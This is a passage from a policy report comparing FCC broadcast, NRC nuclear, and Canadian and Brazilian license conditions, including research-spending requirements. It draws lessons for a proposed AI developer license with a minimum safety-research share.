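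Three hours is only 2.4% of a 126-hour week, but the guideline did lead stations to air programs labeled educational. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania studied the programs that Philadelphia's commercial stations labeled this way in the late 1990s. Its researchers scored episodes for features such as a clear lesson and relevance to children's lives. They rated most of the programs at least moderately educational, but found little educational content in between a fifth and a quarter of them.

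In 2008, Children Now, a children's advocacy group, published a similar study of commercial stations' programs. It rated 13% of them highly educational, 63% moderately and 23% minimally so. The highly educational share was smaller than in the Annenberg studies. Children Now also found that 59% of stations broadcast only the three hours, and almost none broadcast more than four.

Neither study can show what stations would have broadcast without the guideline. Children Now was also campaigning for better programs, so it had an interest in finding weak ones. Still, both groups found about the same proportion of programs with little educational value, roughly a decade apart. The clustering at three hours suggests that many stations treated the number as a target. In the 1970s the percentages were so low that most stations met them without trying, and the averages showed no such clustering.

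The largest penalty came in 2007, when Univision, a Spanish-language network, agreed to pay $24 million. For about two years, 24 of its stations had counted telenovelas as educational programs, including one about identical twin girls who trade places. The United Church of Christ, which had campaigned on broadcasting since the 1960s, challenged the stations' renewals, which it could do because anyone could watch the show.

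The payment came to $1 million a station and was a record for the FCC at the time, but it was only about 0.2% of the more than $12 billion that investors were paying for Univision. The company needed the FCC's approval for that sale, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly.

In 2019 the FCC loosened the guideline without lowering the total hours, arguing that children had many other sources of educational video by then. Stations can now count programs that air from 6 am, and they can meet the guideline with 156 hours a year, the equivalent of three a week. Up to 52 of those hours can be specials, short items or other programs without a weekly slot. Stations can also move up to 13 hours each quarter to a secondary digital channel, and they report once a year instead of every quarter.

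### How rarely the FCC refuses renewal

Broadcasting scholars have counted roughly 140 licenses that the FCC revoked or refused to renew between 1934 and 1978, or about three a year. Even counting revocations, that is around one for every thousand renewals, at the pace of renewals in the late 1970s. Most of the licenses belonged to small radio stations, and the most common reason for losing one was lying to the FCC. The FCC refused renewals over programming even less often, and no station is known to have lost its license for missing a processing guideline.

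The best-known denial of a license renewal over programming came from a court. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, kept civil rights coverage off the air in a city where almost half the people were Black. In 1955 it cut off a network interview with the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. The United Church of Christ later asked the FCC to deny renewal. In 1965 the FCC gave the station a one-year license without a hearing, on condition that it improve. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1966 that viewers had a right to take part in the renewal process and ordered the FCC to hold a hearing. The FCC did so and renewed the license again. In 1969 the court canceled that renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants.

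The RKO General cases show how long it can take the FCC to refuse a renewal. In 1980 the FCC voted to deny renewal to RKO's television stations in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, largely because of misconduct by its parent company, General Tire, including bribes abroad. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston decision, because RKO had not been honest with the FCC. By then the Boston case was 12 years old. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold any of its 14 remaining licenses, but the company sold its stations before the FCC finished the case.

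Refusal is rare because it destroys most of a station's value and can cut off its viewers, so the owner will fight for years and the agency will look for a milder remedy. Section 309(k) lets the agency renew a license for a shorter term or with conditions.

### A guideline as pressure

An agency that rarely refuses renewals can still influence every station, because no owner wants to be the one refused. That kind of pressure was central to the D.C. Circuit's 1998 decision in *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC*.

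The FCC's equal employment rules required stations to recruit women and minorities and to review their own results. For years, FCC staff had used a processing guideline to decide which stations to examine more closely. A station met the guideline if women's and minorities' shares of its staff were at least half their shares of the local labor force. If minorities made up 20% of local workers, for example, they had to make up at least 10% of the station's staff to meet it.

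When the church applied to renew the licenses of its two Missouri radio stations, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected to its hiring record. The church replied that some jobs required knowledge of Lutheran doctrine or classical music. The FCC renewed the licenses but ordered the church to recruit more widely, file regular reports and pay a $25,000 fine for a lack of candor.

The FCC argued that the guideline was only a screening tool and that the rules never required anyone to hire based on race. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a licensed company will try hard to avoid a government audit, and that the surest way to avoid one was to hire enough people from the relevant groups. The rules therefore pressured stations to make decisions based on race. The Constitution allows this only for the strongest reasons, and the judges found the FCC's reasons insufficient.

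The constitutional defect was the use of race, so the ruling would not by itself defeat a guideline on research spending. But the court's account of how companies behave applies to such a guideline too. If agency staff renewed Larkfield's license automatically at a 20% safety research share and investigated it at 19%, its executives would treat 20% as compulsory. Supporters of a floor might welcome that, but it also means that calling the number a guideline would do little to protect it in court.

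### Pressure on broadcasters in 2025 and 2026

The FCC has recently used license renewals and merger reviews against broadcasters whose programs President Trump dislikes. President Nixon had a similar idea in 1972, when he said privately that *The Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television stations' licenses. His allies later challenged two of those licenses.

A company that holds broadcast licenses cannot complete a sale until the FCC approves the transfer of those licenses to the new owner. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over an interview on *60 Minutes*. Later that month the FCC approved Paramount's sale to Skydance. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS, although no rule required either.

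In September 2025, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr criticized remarks by ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that the agency might act if companies did not. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion purchase, dropped Kimmel's show within hours, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar said it decided without any contact with the FCC. Nobody outside the company can know whether the pending purchase influenced its decision.

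In April 2026, the day after Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke, the FCC ordered all eight television stations the network owns to apply early for license renewal. Their licenses had between two and five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*. The agency had not used its power to demand early applications in more than half a century and had never reviewed all of one network's stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

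Carr said instead that the order arose from an investigation into whether diversity programs at Disney, ABC's owner, broke the equal employment rules, and that Disney had been slow to hand over documents. In the 1990s the FCC had used the same body of rules to press stations to hire more minorities. When officials can enforce the same duty in opposite directions, license holders have little idea what will satisfy them.

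The stations applied under protest on May 28. The next day the FCC published a notice reminding all broadcasters of their public interest obligations, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). The National Association of Broadcasters called the order unprecedented and said it created uncertainty for the whole industry.

Disney sued in August. Carr answered that the company was in the wrong court at the wrong time, since the FCC had made no decision about the licenses (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). ABC's lawyer argued that the wait was itself the punishment and compared it to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*).

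The Act supports ABC's point. *47 USC 307* bars the FCC from granting a renewal more than 30 days before the old license expires, so a station that applied five years early could not get its renewal for almost five years. The limit applies only to grants, so it would not stop the FCC from opening a hearing or moving toward a refusal in the meantime.

On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the early review. She wrote that "this is not a close case" and that Carr had treated Trump's rhetoric as "his marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She found that the threat of losing a license was enough to chill the speech of a broadcaster of ordinary firmness, even if the FCC never carried it out. The FCC said the ruling was wrong on the facts and the law and that it expected to win in the end.

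AliKhan refused ABC's second request, which was to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to influence its editorial decisions. She said the network had not specified what those future threats might be, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. A chairman's remark in an interview, or an informal request like those the White House made to OpenAI in June, is harder to challenge in court than an order with a date and a deadline, like the one ABC fought.

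An agency can also favor a company by waiting. An advocacy group has asked the D.C. Circuit to order the FCC to review a challenge to Fox's television license in Philadelphia, and the agency has opposed the request (Law360, *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*). The Fox and ABC cases involve different complaints and procedures, so the contrast doesn't prove bias, but it does show that much depends on the agency's control of the timetable.

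### What carries over to a research quota

The FCC repealed its percentages because stations already exceeded them. In the 1970s, the average television station broadcast 243% of the non-entertainment guideline. Developers, by contrast, would start below a required share for safety research. If a law required a third of research compute to go to safety, Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July 2026 would be 18% of the requirement. News also brings in viewers and advertising, whereas much of the benefit of safety research goes to a developer's rivals and the public. The FCC's main argument for repeal is therefore weak against a research floor, at least until developers devote much more compute to safety than they do now.

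The children's guideline is the closer match, because it made companies supply something that the market did not reward. It also shows that companies are likely to supply close to the minimum, with mixed quality and some relabeled products. Larkfield could count ordinary product testing as safety research, as Univision counted telenovelas as education. The church that caught Univision could do so by watching television, but nobody outside Larkfield can watch its research, so a quota would need published results or auditors with access to the company's records.

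For research, one advantage of a processing guideline over a rigid minimum is that commissioners could accept equivalent contributions. Suppose Larkfield spent 17% on safety against a guideline of 20%, but had paid for a shared test laboratory that four other developers used. Commissioners could count the laboratory as making up the difference, much as the FCC could accept educational specials in place of weekly programs. But deciding case by case would also let officials favor or punish a company.

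A research license would also need limits on when the agency could start a renewal review. ABC's licenses had years to run, yet the FCC put all eight under review in a single day, and the network waited almost seven months for a court to stop the reviews. A statute could allow early renewal proceedings only for listed violations and require the agency to state its evidence before opening one.

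## What nuclear operating licenses require and how conditions change

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a federal license to build or operate a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued these licenses since 1975. They carry far more duties than broadcast licenses do, including several financial ones. A reactor's owner must save for dismantling the plant, insure it against accidents and sign a contract with the Energy Department for the disposal of its waste. The waste contract is the closest US precedent for a minimum requirement for safety research, because Congress required owners to pay toward a shared safety problem to get or renew a license.

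### Permits, licenses and renewals

For decades, the owner of a nuclear plant needed a construction permit and then an operating license. The NRC issued the permit based on a preliminary design and considered the license while the plant was being built. An owner could therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant and fail to get permission to run it. Seabrook's owners finished their New Hampshire reactor in 1986 but waited until 1990 for a full-power license, largely because of a dispute over evacuation plans. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, because local and state officials refused to take part in emergency planning.

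In 1989 the NRC created a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The agency settles the main design questions first and specifies in the license the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass. The owner can start the reactor once the NRC finds that the plant has passed them. The NRC issued the combined license for Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in February 2012 and made that finding in August 2022.

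An AI developer that needed one license to train a model and another to release it would face the same problem as Seabrook. Larkfield could spend $140 million on a training run and then fail to get permission to release the model. A combined license for AI would state before training which tests the model had to pass. That would protect Larkfield's investment, but evaluators often learn what to test for only after using the model.

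The Act limits an operating license to 40 years. Congress chose that figure for financial and antitrust reasons, not because reactors wear out at that age. The NRC can then renew the license for up to 20 years at a time. If the owner applies at least five years before the license expires, the license stays in force until the NRC decides. Unlike the FCC, which reviews a station's past record, the NRC mainly considers how the owner will manage aging equipment and how running the plant for longer would affect the environment. It leaves most other safety issues to its routine inspections. Most US reactors are already running past 40 years, according to an NRC proposal summarized in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency is not known to have refused a power reactor's renewal on safety grounds.

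### How the NRC changes a license during its term

The NRC can change a license's conditions at any time, because twenty years is too long to wait before updating a safety rule. Section 50.54 of its regulations lists conditions that apply to every reactor license. One makes the license subject to all of the NRC's present and future rules and orders. Another requires a plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. Like a required minimum of safety research, this staffing rule fixes an input instead of a result, but an inspector can check it by counting people. A third condition, section 50.54(f), requires the owner to answer the NRC's questions in writing and under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the license.

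The NRC can also issue an order to one owner or to many at once. Owners can ask for a hearing, but an order can take effect immediately if public safety requires it.

New requirements for existing plants, known as backfits, multiplied after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the NRC and the utilities disagreed about what counted as a backfit. The GAO wanted a designated official to approve each one based on a documented analysis showing that it would substantially increase protection. The NRC adopted a similar rule in 1985, which also required the benefits to justify the costs.

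The D.C. Circuit struck down that rule in 1987. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the court held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what that means, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The agency may weigh costs only for protection beyond that level. The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988, which remains largely the same today. The table is based on the text of *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

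| Purpose of the new requirement | What the NRC must show | Must the benefits justify the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Make a plant comply with its license, existing rules or its owner's written commitments | a documented evaluation | no |
| Ensure adequate protection | a documented evaluation | no |
| Redefine how much protection is adequate | a documented evaluation | no |
| Improve safety further | a substantial increase in protection | yes |

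Suppose a new $3 million pump would reduce the expected radiation dose to the public by 10 person-rem a year for a plant's remaining 20 years. (A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, equal to a thousandth of a rem received by each of 1,000 people.) Under guidance it adopted in 2022, the NRC values each person-rem avoided at about $5,200, so the benefit is 10 × 20 × $5,200, or $1.04 million before discounting. The NRC could require the pump as an improvement beyond adequate protection only if it found other benefits worth nearly $2 million. But if the plant needed the pump to protect the public adequately, the NRC would have to require it regardless of cost.

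The NRC has never defined adequate protection as a number. A great deal therefore depends on which row of the table its commissioners choose.

### The orders after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders to US reactor owners. The first required all owners to obtain portable equipment and prepare plans to keep fuel cool if a plant lost its normal power and cooling. The second required owners of reactors with containment designs like Fukushima's to install reliable vents to relieve pressure. The third required better water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel.

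The NRC said the portable equipment and the vents were necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their costs. The commissioners did not make that finding for the gauges and instead exempted that order from the backfit rule. They could do this because the rule was their own, and a cost test in a statute would have been harder to avoid.

Later proposals were less successful. The NRC's staff wanted filters on the vents to trap radioactive material during a meltdown, at a cost of roughly $15 million per reactor. The benefits they could put into dollars were worth less than that, but they argued that other benefits made up the difference. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they decided not to pursue a filter rule. In 2019 they voted 3–2 to remove from another rule a requirement to protect the emergency equipment against newly estimated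 floods and earthquakes.

A research condition would be hard to justify under a similar rule. To raise Larkfield's safety share from 9% to one third, an AI agency would have to show that the extra $243 million of research a year was worth its cost. Nobody can estimate the value of discoveries that researchers have not made. The agency could call the research necessary for adequate protection, but it would then have to explain why a company at 32% was unsafe and one at 34% was safe. A minimum share would be easier to defend if Congress put the number in the statute or told the agency to set one without a cost-benefit test.

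### Money for closure and accidents

A closed reactor earns nothing, yet removing its radioactive parts costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The NRC therefore requires owners to provide for the cost in advance. For a pressurized-water reactor, the most common US type, with a thermal power of P megawatts (between 1,200 and 3,400), the minimum in millions of dollars is

M = (75 + 0.0088 × P) × (0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B)

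The first bracket is the cost in 1986 dollars. L, E and B are the current costs of labor, energy and waste burial as multiples of their 1986 levels.

For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the first bracket comes to 101.4. If labor and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial costs ten times as much, the second comes to 1.95 + 0.39 + 2.2 = 4.54, and the minimum is about $460 million. The owner can build up this sum in an outside trust fund while the plant runs, and must normally report the balance every two years. The formula excludes the costs of storing used fuel and demolishing non-radioactive buildings. A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let owners of some new reactors use a lower estimate based on the reactor's own design, according to Nuclear News.

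The decommissioning trust fund protects the public if a reactor's owner goes bankrupt. An AI license could similarly require a developer to put research money in trust, so that it could not cancel the research when cash ran short. Setting the amount would be harder for AI research than for decommissioning, because engineers have already dismantled several reactors and know roughly what the job costs.

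The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owner of a large reactor to buy $500 million of liability insurance for the site. If an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than that, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With 95 reactors, the total available is about $16.3 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that level, and critics call this cap a subsidy. Section 50.54 also requires about $1.06 billion of property insurance, and any payout must go first to making the damaged reactor safe and cleaning it up.

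Every owner pays for a bad accident at any plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run theirs. A pool of AI developers would have the same advantage but far fewer members. Five companies would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear pool.

### The waste contract and its fee

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for burying used reactor fuel and made reactor owners pay for it. Under Section 302, as it stands in the U.S. Code, the NRC "shall not issue or renew" a reactor license unless the owner has signed a disposal contract with the Energy Department or is negotiating for one in good faith. The owner pays a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour the reactor generates and sells. In return, the department had to begin disposing of the fuel by January 31, 1998.

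US reactors generated 753.9 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, according to *The Legal Problems of Spent Nuclear Fuel Disposal* (2002). At a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, the fee on that output would be about $754 million, close to the $750 million a year that Electricity Forum reports. The owner of a one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time would owe about $7.9 million a year. Because the fee is based on metered electricity, an owner would find it hard to dispute the amount.

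The money goes into a separate fund at the Treasury. The department can spend it only on waste disposal, including research tied to the disposal program, and only when Congress appropriates it. Every year the Secretary of Energy must check whether the fee brings in too much or too little and, if it does, propose a change to Congress.

The government was able to collect the fees because no owner could keep a reactor licensed without signing a contract to pay them, but it never built the repository. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department applied for a license to build there in 2008, then tried to withdraw the application in 2010 amid strong opposition from Nevada. Congress soon stopped funding the project. By then owners had paid more than $20 billion in fees, and the fund has since grown to over $40 billion with interest.

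The department broke its contracts by missing the 1998 deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Liability Arising from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act (NWPA) of 1982* explains. Owners sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves and have recovered more than $10 billion. Taxpayers cover those damages because a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not pay them from the waste fund.

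In November 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Secretary to propose a fee of zero until the department followed the Act again or Congress adopted another plan. The department had estimated that the fund would end up between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus, a range the judges considered useless for deciding whether the fee was right. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014. Owners still need the contract to get or renew a license, but they currently pay no per-kilowatt-hour fee under it.

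The government's failure to open a repository also delayed licensing. In 2012 the same court found that the NRC had not properly studied what would happen if no repository ever opened. The agency then stopped issuing final decisions on new and renewed reactor licenses for about two years, even for owners who had paid everything they owed.

Congress could copy section 302 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act by requiring each developer to pay into a shared fund for safety research before it could get a license. This would address the free-rider problem more directly than setting a minimum for each company's own research, because every developer would pay and the fund could publish the results. But the nuclear waste fund shows that a license condition can raise money without ensuring that the work gets done. An AI statute could reduce that risk by letting an independent body spend the money without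 a yearly appropriation, and by automatically suspending developers' payments if that body did not award grants on time.

At a wholesale electricity price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the waste fee was 2.5% of the price. The same rate on Larkfield's $140 million training run would raise $3.5 million, far less than a one-third research share, so the rate would also need thought. If developers needed less compute for each new model, a charge on training compute could bring in less money just as models became more dangerous.

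### The industry's own inspector

Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that operates a US power reactor belongs to it. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to grade each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades confidential but shares them among the industry's chief executives, so a company's peers know when its plant gets a poor grade. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums.

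INPO could not always make a company improve. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left within months. By then the shutdown was costing the company revenue every day, so INPO's influence depended at least partly on the NRC's power to close the plant.

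US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. Part of the increase came from fewer unplanned shutdowns, which are also a sign of safer operation. INPO deserves some of the credit, but so do the NRC's stricter inspections and the new owners who bought many plants in the 1990s. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because there is no comparison group of reactors without it.

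AI developers could set up a similar body, which could review confidential work that no outside auditor has the expertise to judge. Competition would hinder it more than it hindered INPO. In the 1980s most utilities had local monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Illinois how to maintain its pumps. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their training methods closely. If the new body were as secretive as INPO, the public could not tell whether the companies were overlooking one another's failures.

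### Whether licensing stopped reactor building

Critics of AI licensing often cite the decline of nuclear construction as a warning. US reactors completed in the early 1970s typically took five or six years to build, while those completed in the late 1980s took more than ten. The average cost of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 was about three times the original estimate, excluding interest.

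Changing requirements were part of the cause. Owners had to redesign and rebuild parts of plants already under construction, and delay was expensive because they had borrowed so much. If an owner had borrowed $5 billion at 10% interest, another year of waiting cost $500 million. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes how the NRC put existing plants ahead of new licenses after Three Mile Island and imposed stricter operating standards. Owners complained that detailed rules distracted them from the most important safety problems. In 2000, under pressure from Congress, the NRC introduced an oversight system based more on measured performance.

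The timing suggests that regulation was not the main cause of nuclear power's decline in the US. Utilities canceled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and they began canceling well before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to less than half that, and interest rates were rising. Engineers at MIT later attributed over half of the growth in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Regulation can raise those expenses, but so can poor management and unfinished designs.

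The combined license provides a better test, because it removed most of the risk of new demands late in construction. By 2018 the NRC had issued combined licenses for 14 reactors, and getting a license was not the main obstacle for them. Owners have finished only two, Vogtle 3 and 4. The NRC took four years to review Vogtle's application, but construction took more than a decade, and the cost rose from $14 billion to about $35 billion. Most of the other owners never started building, largely because natural gas had become cheap.

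Licensing can still deter companies from applying at all. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million to prepare its first design for NRC approval. South Korea, however, also licenses reactors and has built a series of similar ones at falling cost, which suggests that repeating a stable design matters more to cost than whether the government requires a license.

The benefits are harder to measure. The US reactors now running have operated for more than 40 years on average, and including closed plants, the country has roughly 5,000 reactor-years of experience. Only one large US commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island, has had a meltdown, and studies have found no clear increase in deaths from its radiation. But one accident is too few to estimate the underlying risk precisely. Assuming a constant rate, one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible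 with a true rate anywhere from one in about 900 reactor-years to one in about 200,000. The record also cannot show how many accidents would have happened under a looser system.

It also leaves out harm from plants that nobody built. Two NASA scientists estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by reducing air pollution from fossil fuels. If licensing kept even a small share of nuclear capacity from being built, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented. An AI agency would face the same difficulty, because the public would notice a disaster caused by a model the agency had approved but not a medical discovery that a delayed model would have made.

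Delay is the more serious problem for AI. A reactor can run for 60 years or more, so a four-year review is short compared with its operating life, but developers often replace a frontier model within a year.

### The rules of 2024 to 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress accepted part of the argument about cost and delay. It told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use or benefits of nuclear energy, lowered hourly fees for applicants with advanced reactor designs, and set deadlines for some reviews. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 went further, calling for a complete revision of the NRC's rules within 18 months. It also called for deadlines of 18 months for decisions about new reactors and 12 months for decisions about keeping existing ones running.

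The NRC had already been writing new rules for advanced reactors, called Part 53, and finished them in March 2026. Its older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed exemptions. NRC chairman Ho Nieh called that process "inefficient" and "not predictable," according to Power Magazine. Part 53 applies to any type of reactor and lets designers justify more of their choices with risk analysis. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. The rules are too new to have produced results.

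The NRC issued two more final rules in October. One lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has already approved as demonstrations, as long as they identify any differences from the commercial plant (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). The other speeds up hearings in which opponents challenge a license, which often took years. Under the new rule, hearings begin as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an issue for argument, while its staff are still reviewing the application, and most should end within about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). Neither rule changes the safety standards applicants must meet.

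In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts to new designs and other significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change.

Several proposals would change the license conditions. The July package would double license renewals to 40 years and set new thresholds for design changes that the NRC initiates. The agency says the package could save up to $1.86 billion. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists another proposal, from September, to revise how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants. Officials expected to finish the July package in December, but *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gave a date of February 26, 2027,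 three months after the executive order's deadline.

The most disputed proposal would drop a principle that has guided radiation protection for 50 years, according to the Associated Press' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The principle requires plants to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that the limits themselves would stay the same. Under the change, plants would still have to meet those limits but would no longer have to keep reducing doses below them.

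### What an AI license could borrow

Nuclear regulators combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged, and they aim for less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a model that deceives its users, so an AI agency told to ensure "adequate protection" would have to rely much more on judgment. Safety research might eventually supply the missing measurements, which is one reason to fund it.

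The nuclear system also depends on licensing a particular plant at a known address. The NRC stations inspectors there full time, much as Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside AI laboratories. Inspectors at Larkfield could watch its training runs and examine its research records, but they could not track copies of a model once it was stolen or published.

Fees are another way to pay for research. Federal law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from applicants and license holders, and each operating reactor pays roughly $5 million a year. Part of that money funds the NRC's own safety research, whose results do not depend on what the companies choose to study. An AI agency with a similar fee could hire researchers to test developers' safety methods, though it would have to compete with those developers for staff and would need access to their models. A court could treat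 the charge as a fee or a tax, depending on how Congress wrote it.

The 2026 changes show that a president can rewrite much of a licensing regime without a new statute. If an AI agency set a minimum research requirement by regulation, a later administration could try to lower it the same way. Congress wrote the waste contract requirement into law, and it still applies more than a decade after the fee fell to zero.

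## Licenses that already require research spending

The nuclear waste fee made reactor owners pay toward a shared problem but left the work to the government. Canada and Brazil have required license holders to spend a share of their revenue on research. None of these research requirements is about safety, and most of the rates are far below the shares proposed for AI, but they are the best available evidence of how companies respond to a research quota.

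### Two percent of mobile revenue in Canada

The Canadian condition dates from 1983, when the government licensed Cantel, the mobile phone company now called Rogers. The condition soon became part of most long-term spectrum licenses, which let a company use certain radio frequencies. As worded in Industry Canada's *Guidelines for Compliance with the Radio Authorization Condition of Licence* (2014), it required the holder to invest at least 2% of its adjusted gross revenues from the license in research and development, "averaged over the term of the licence". Adjusted revenues were total service revenues minus bad debts, sales taxes, third parties' commissions and payments to other carriers.

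If a license brought in C$1 billion of adjusted revenue a year for ten years, the company would owe C$200 million of research spending over that period. It could spend C$10 million a year for nine years and C$110 million in the tenth. Averaging suits research because research costs vary from year to year, but it also meant that the department could rarely prove a breach until the license had nearly expired.

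The department took its definition of research from tax law. To count, work had to relate to telecommunications and be a systematic investigation by experiment or analysis. It could be basic research, applied research or the development of better products, but not market research, routine data collection, quality control or routine testing. Canada's tax agency was already judging claims under these rules, so companies knew roughly what would count. No tax agency has defined AI safety research, but excluding routine testing would block one obvious way for Larkfield to relabel other spending as safety research.

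The 2007 edition of Industry Canada's *Guidelines for Compliance with the Radio Authorization Condition of Licence* listed five ways to comply. A company could do the research itself, pay a contractor, fund a nonprofit research center, fund a university, or work with a small business. Under the last three options, the company did not need any right to use the results, so research that mainly helped its rivals still counted. But a company did not have to choose any of those three.

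Oversight became lighter over time. In 2007 each company had to submit an audited statement of its research spending every year. By 2014 a signature from an officer, such as the chief financial officer, was enough unless the department asked for an audit. That year the government also exempted any company that, together with its affiliates, had less than C$1 billion in annual wireless revenue. Industry Canada (2014) explained that the rule could be a significant financial and administrative burden for smaller firms. As a result, a company whose revenue rose just past C$1 billion could go from owing nothing to owing about C$20 million a year in research spending.

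The department, by then renamed Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), kept the condition when it renewed licenses in 2018, as its *P5 — I Block Spectrum Licences issued via the 2018 Renewal Process* shows. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, still listed the condition among the costs of a Canadian license in *Canada Spectrum Licensing Best Practice* (2025).

In May 2026, ISED's *Consultation on Amendments to the Tower Siting Process and Decision on Roaming* (2026) removed the research spending condition from all terrestrial spectrum licenses, effective the same day. ISED reasoned that the market had matured and that companies already regularly exceeded 2%, but it published no company figures to support this. It did not wait for the licenses to expire or ask for comments on this change first, which shows how easily a license condition can be removed when a minister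 has the power to amend it.

It is unclear whether the condition produced additional research. Research Money's *Industry Canada reviewing R&D provision for wireless spectrum licence holders* (2009) reported an estimate that companies had spent over C$1 billion while the rule was in place, and that the three largest exceeded the minimum on average. A spokesman for the wireless industry complained that the rule "stimulates paperwork but not R&D". Mark Goldberg, a telecommunications consultant, said as a counterexample that Rogers had met part of its obligation by hiring Ericsson to write network software, and that Ericsson's Montreal laboratory later grew to more than 2,000 people. The laboratory might have grown anyway. Research Money asked Industry Canada for its data and got no answer.

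A fall in research spending after the repeal in May 2026 would suggest that the condition had mattered. But ISED ended the same licensees' annual reports on the same day, as part of what its *Interim Update to the Spectrum Outlook 2023-2027* (2026) describes as reducing red tape. ISED can still request information, but it will no longer receive spending figures routinely.

### Brazil's oil contracts

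Oil companies in Brazil operate under federal government contracts that serve as licenses. Since 1998 these contracts have included a research clause. The industry association IBP (2024) describes the clause as a duty to invest 1% of gross revenue in research, development and innovation, under rules set by the oil regulator, ANP.

In Brazil's oil concession contracts, the research clause covers only fields productive enough to owe the government an extra charge called the special participation. For a covered field with gross revenue of R$10 billion in a year, the company must spend 1%, or R$100 million, on research. Under the older concessions, at least half of that money must go to universities and research institutes accredited by ANP, the oil regulator. The company can spend the rest in its own laboratories or with suppliers. The rate is 0.5% in the contracts for areas that the state transferred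 to Petrobras in 2010. Companies report their spending to ANP, which can refuse to count projects that break its rules.

Moura (2025), in *Cláusula que transforma*, a presentation from ANP, gives the size of the obligation for each year.

| Year | Research obligation (R$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 0.9 |
| 2017 | 1.3 |
| 2018 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 4.4 |
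| 2023 | 3.9 |
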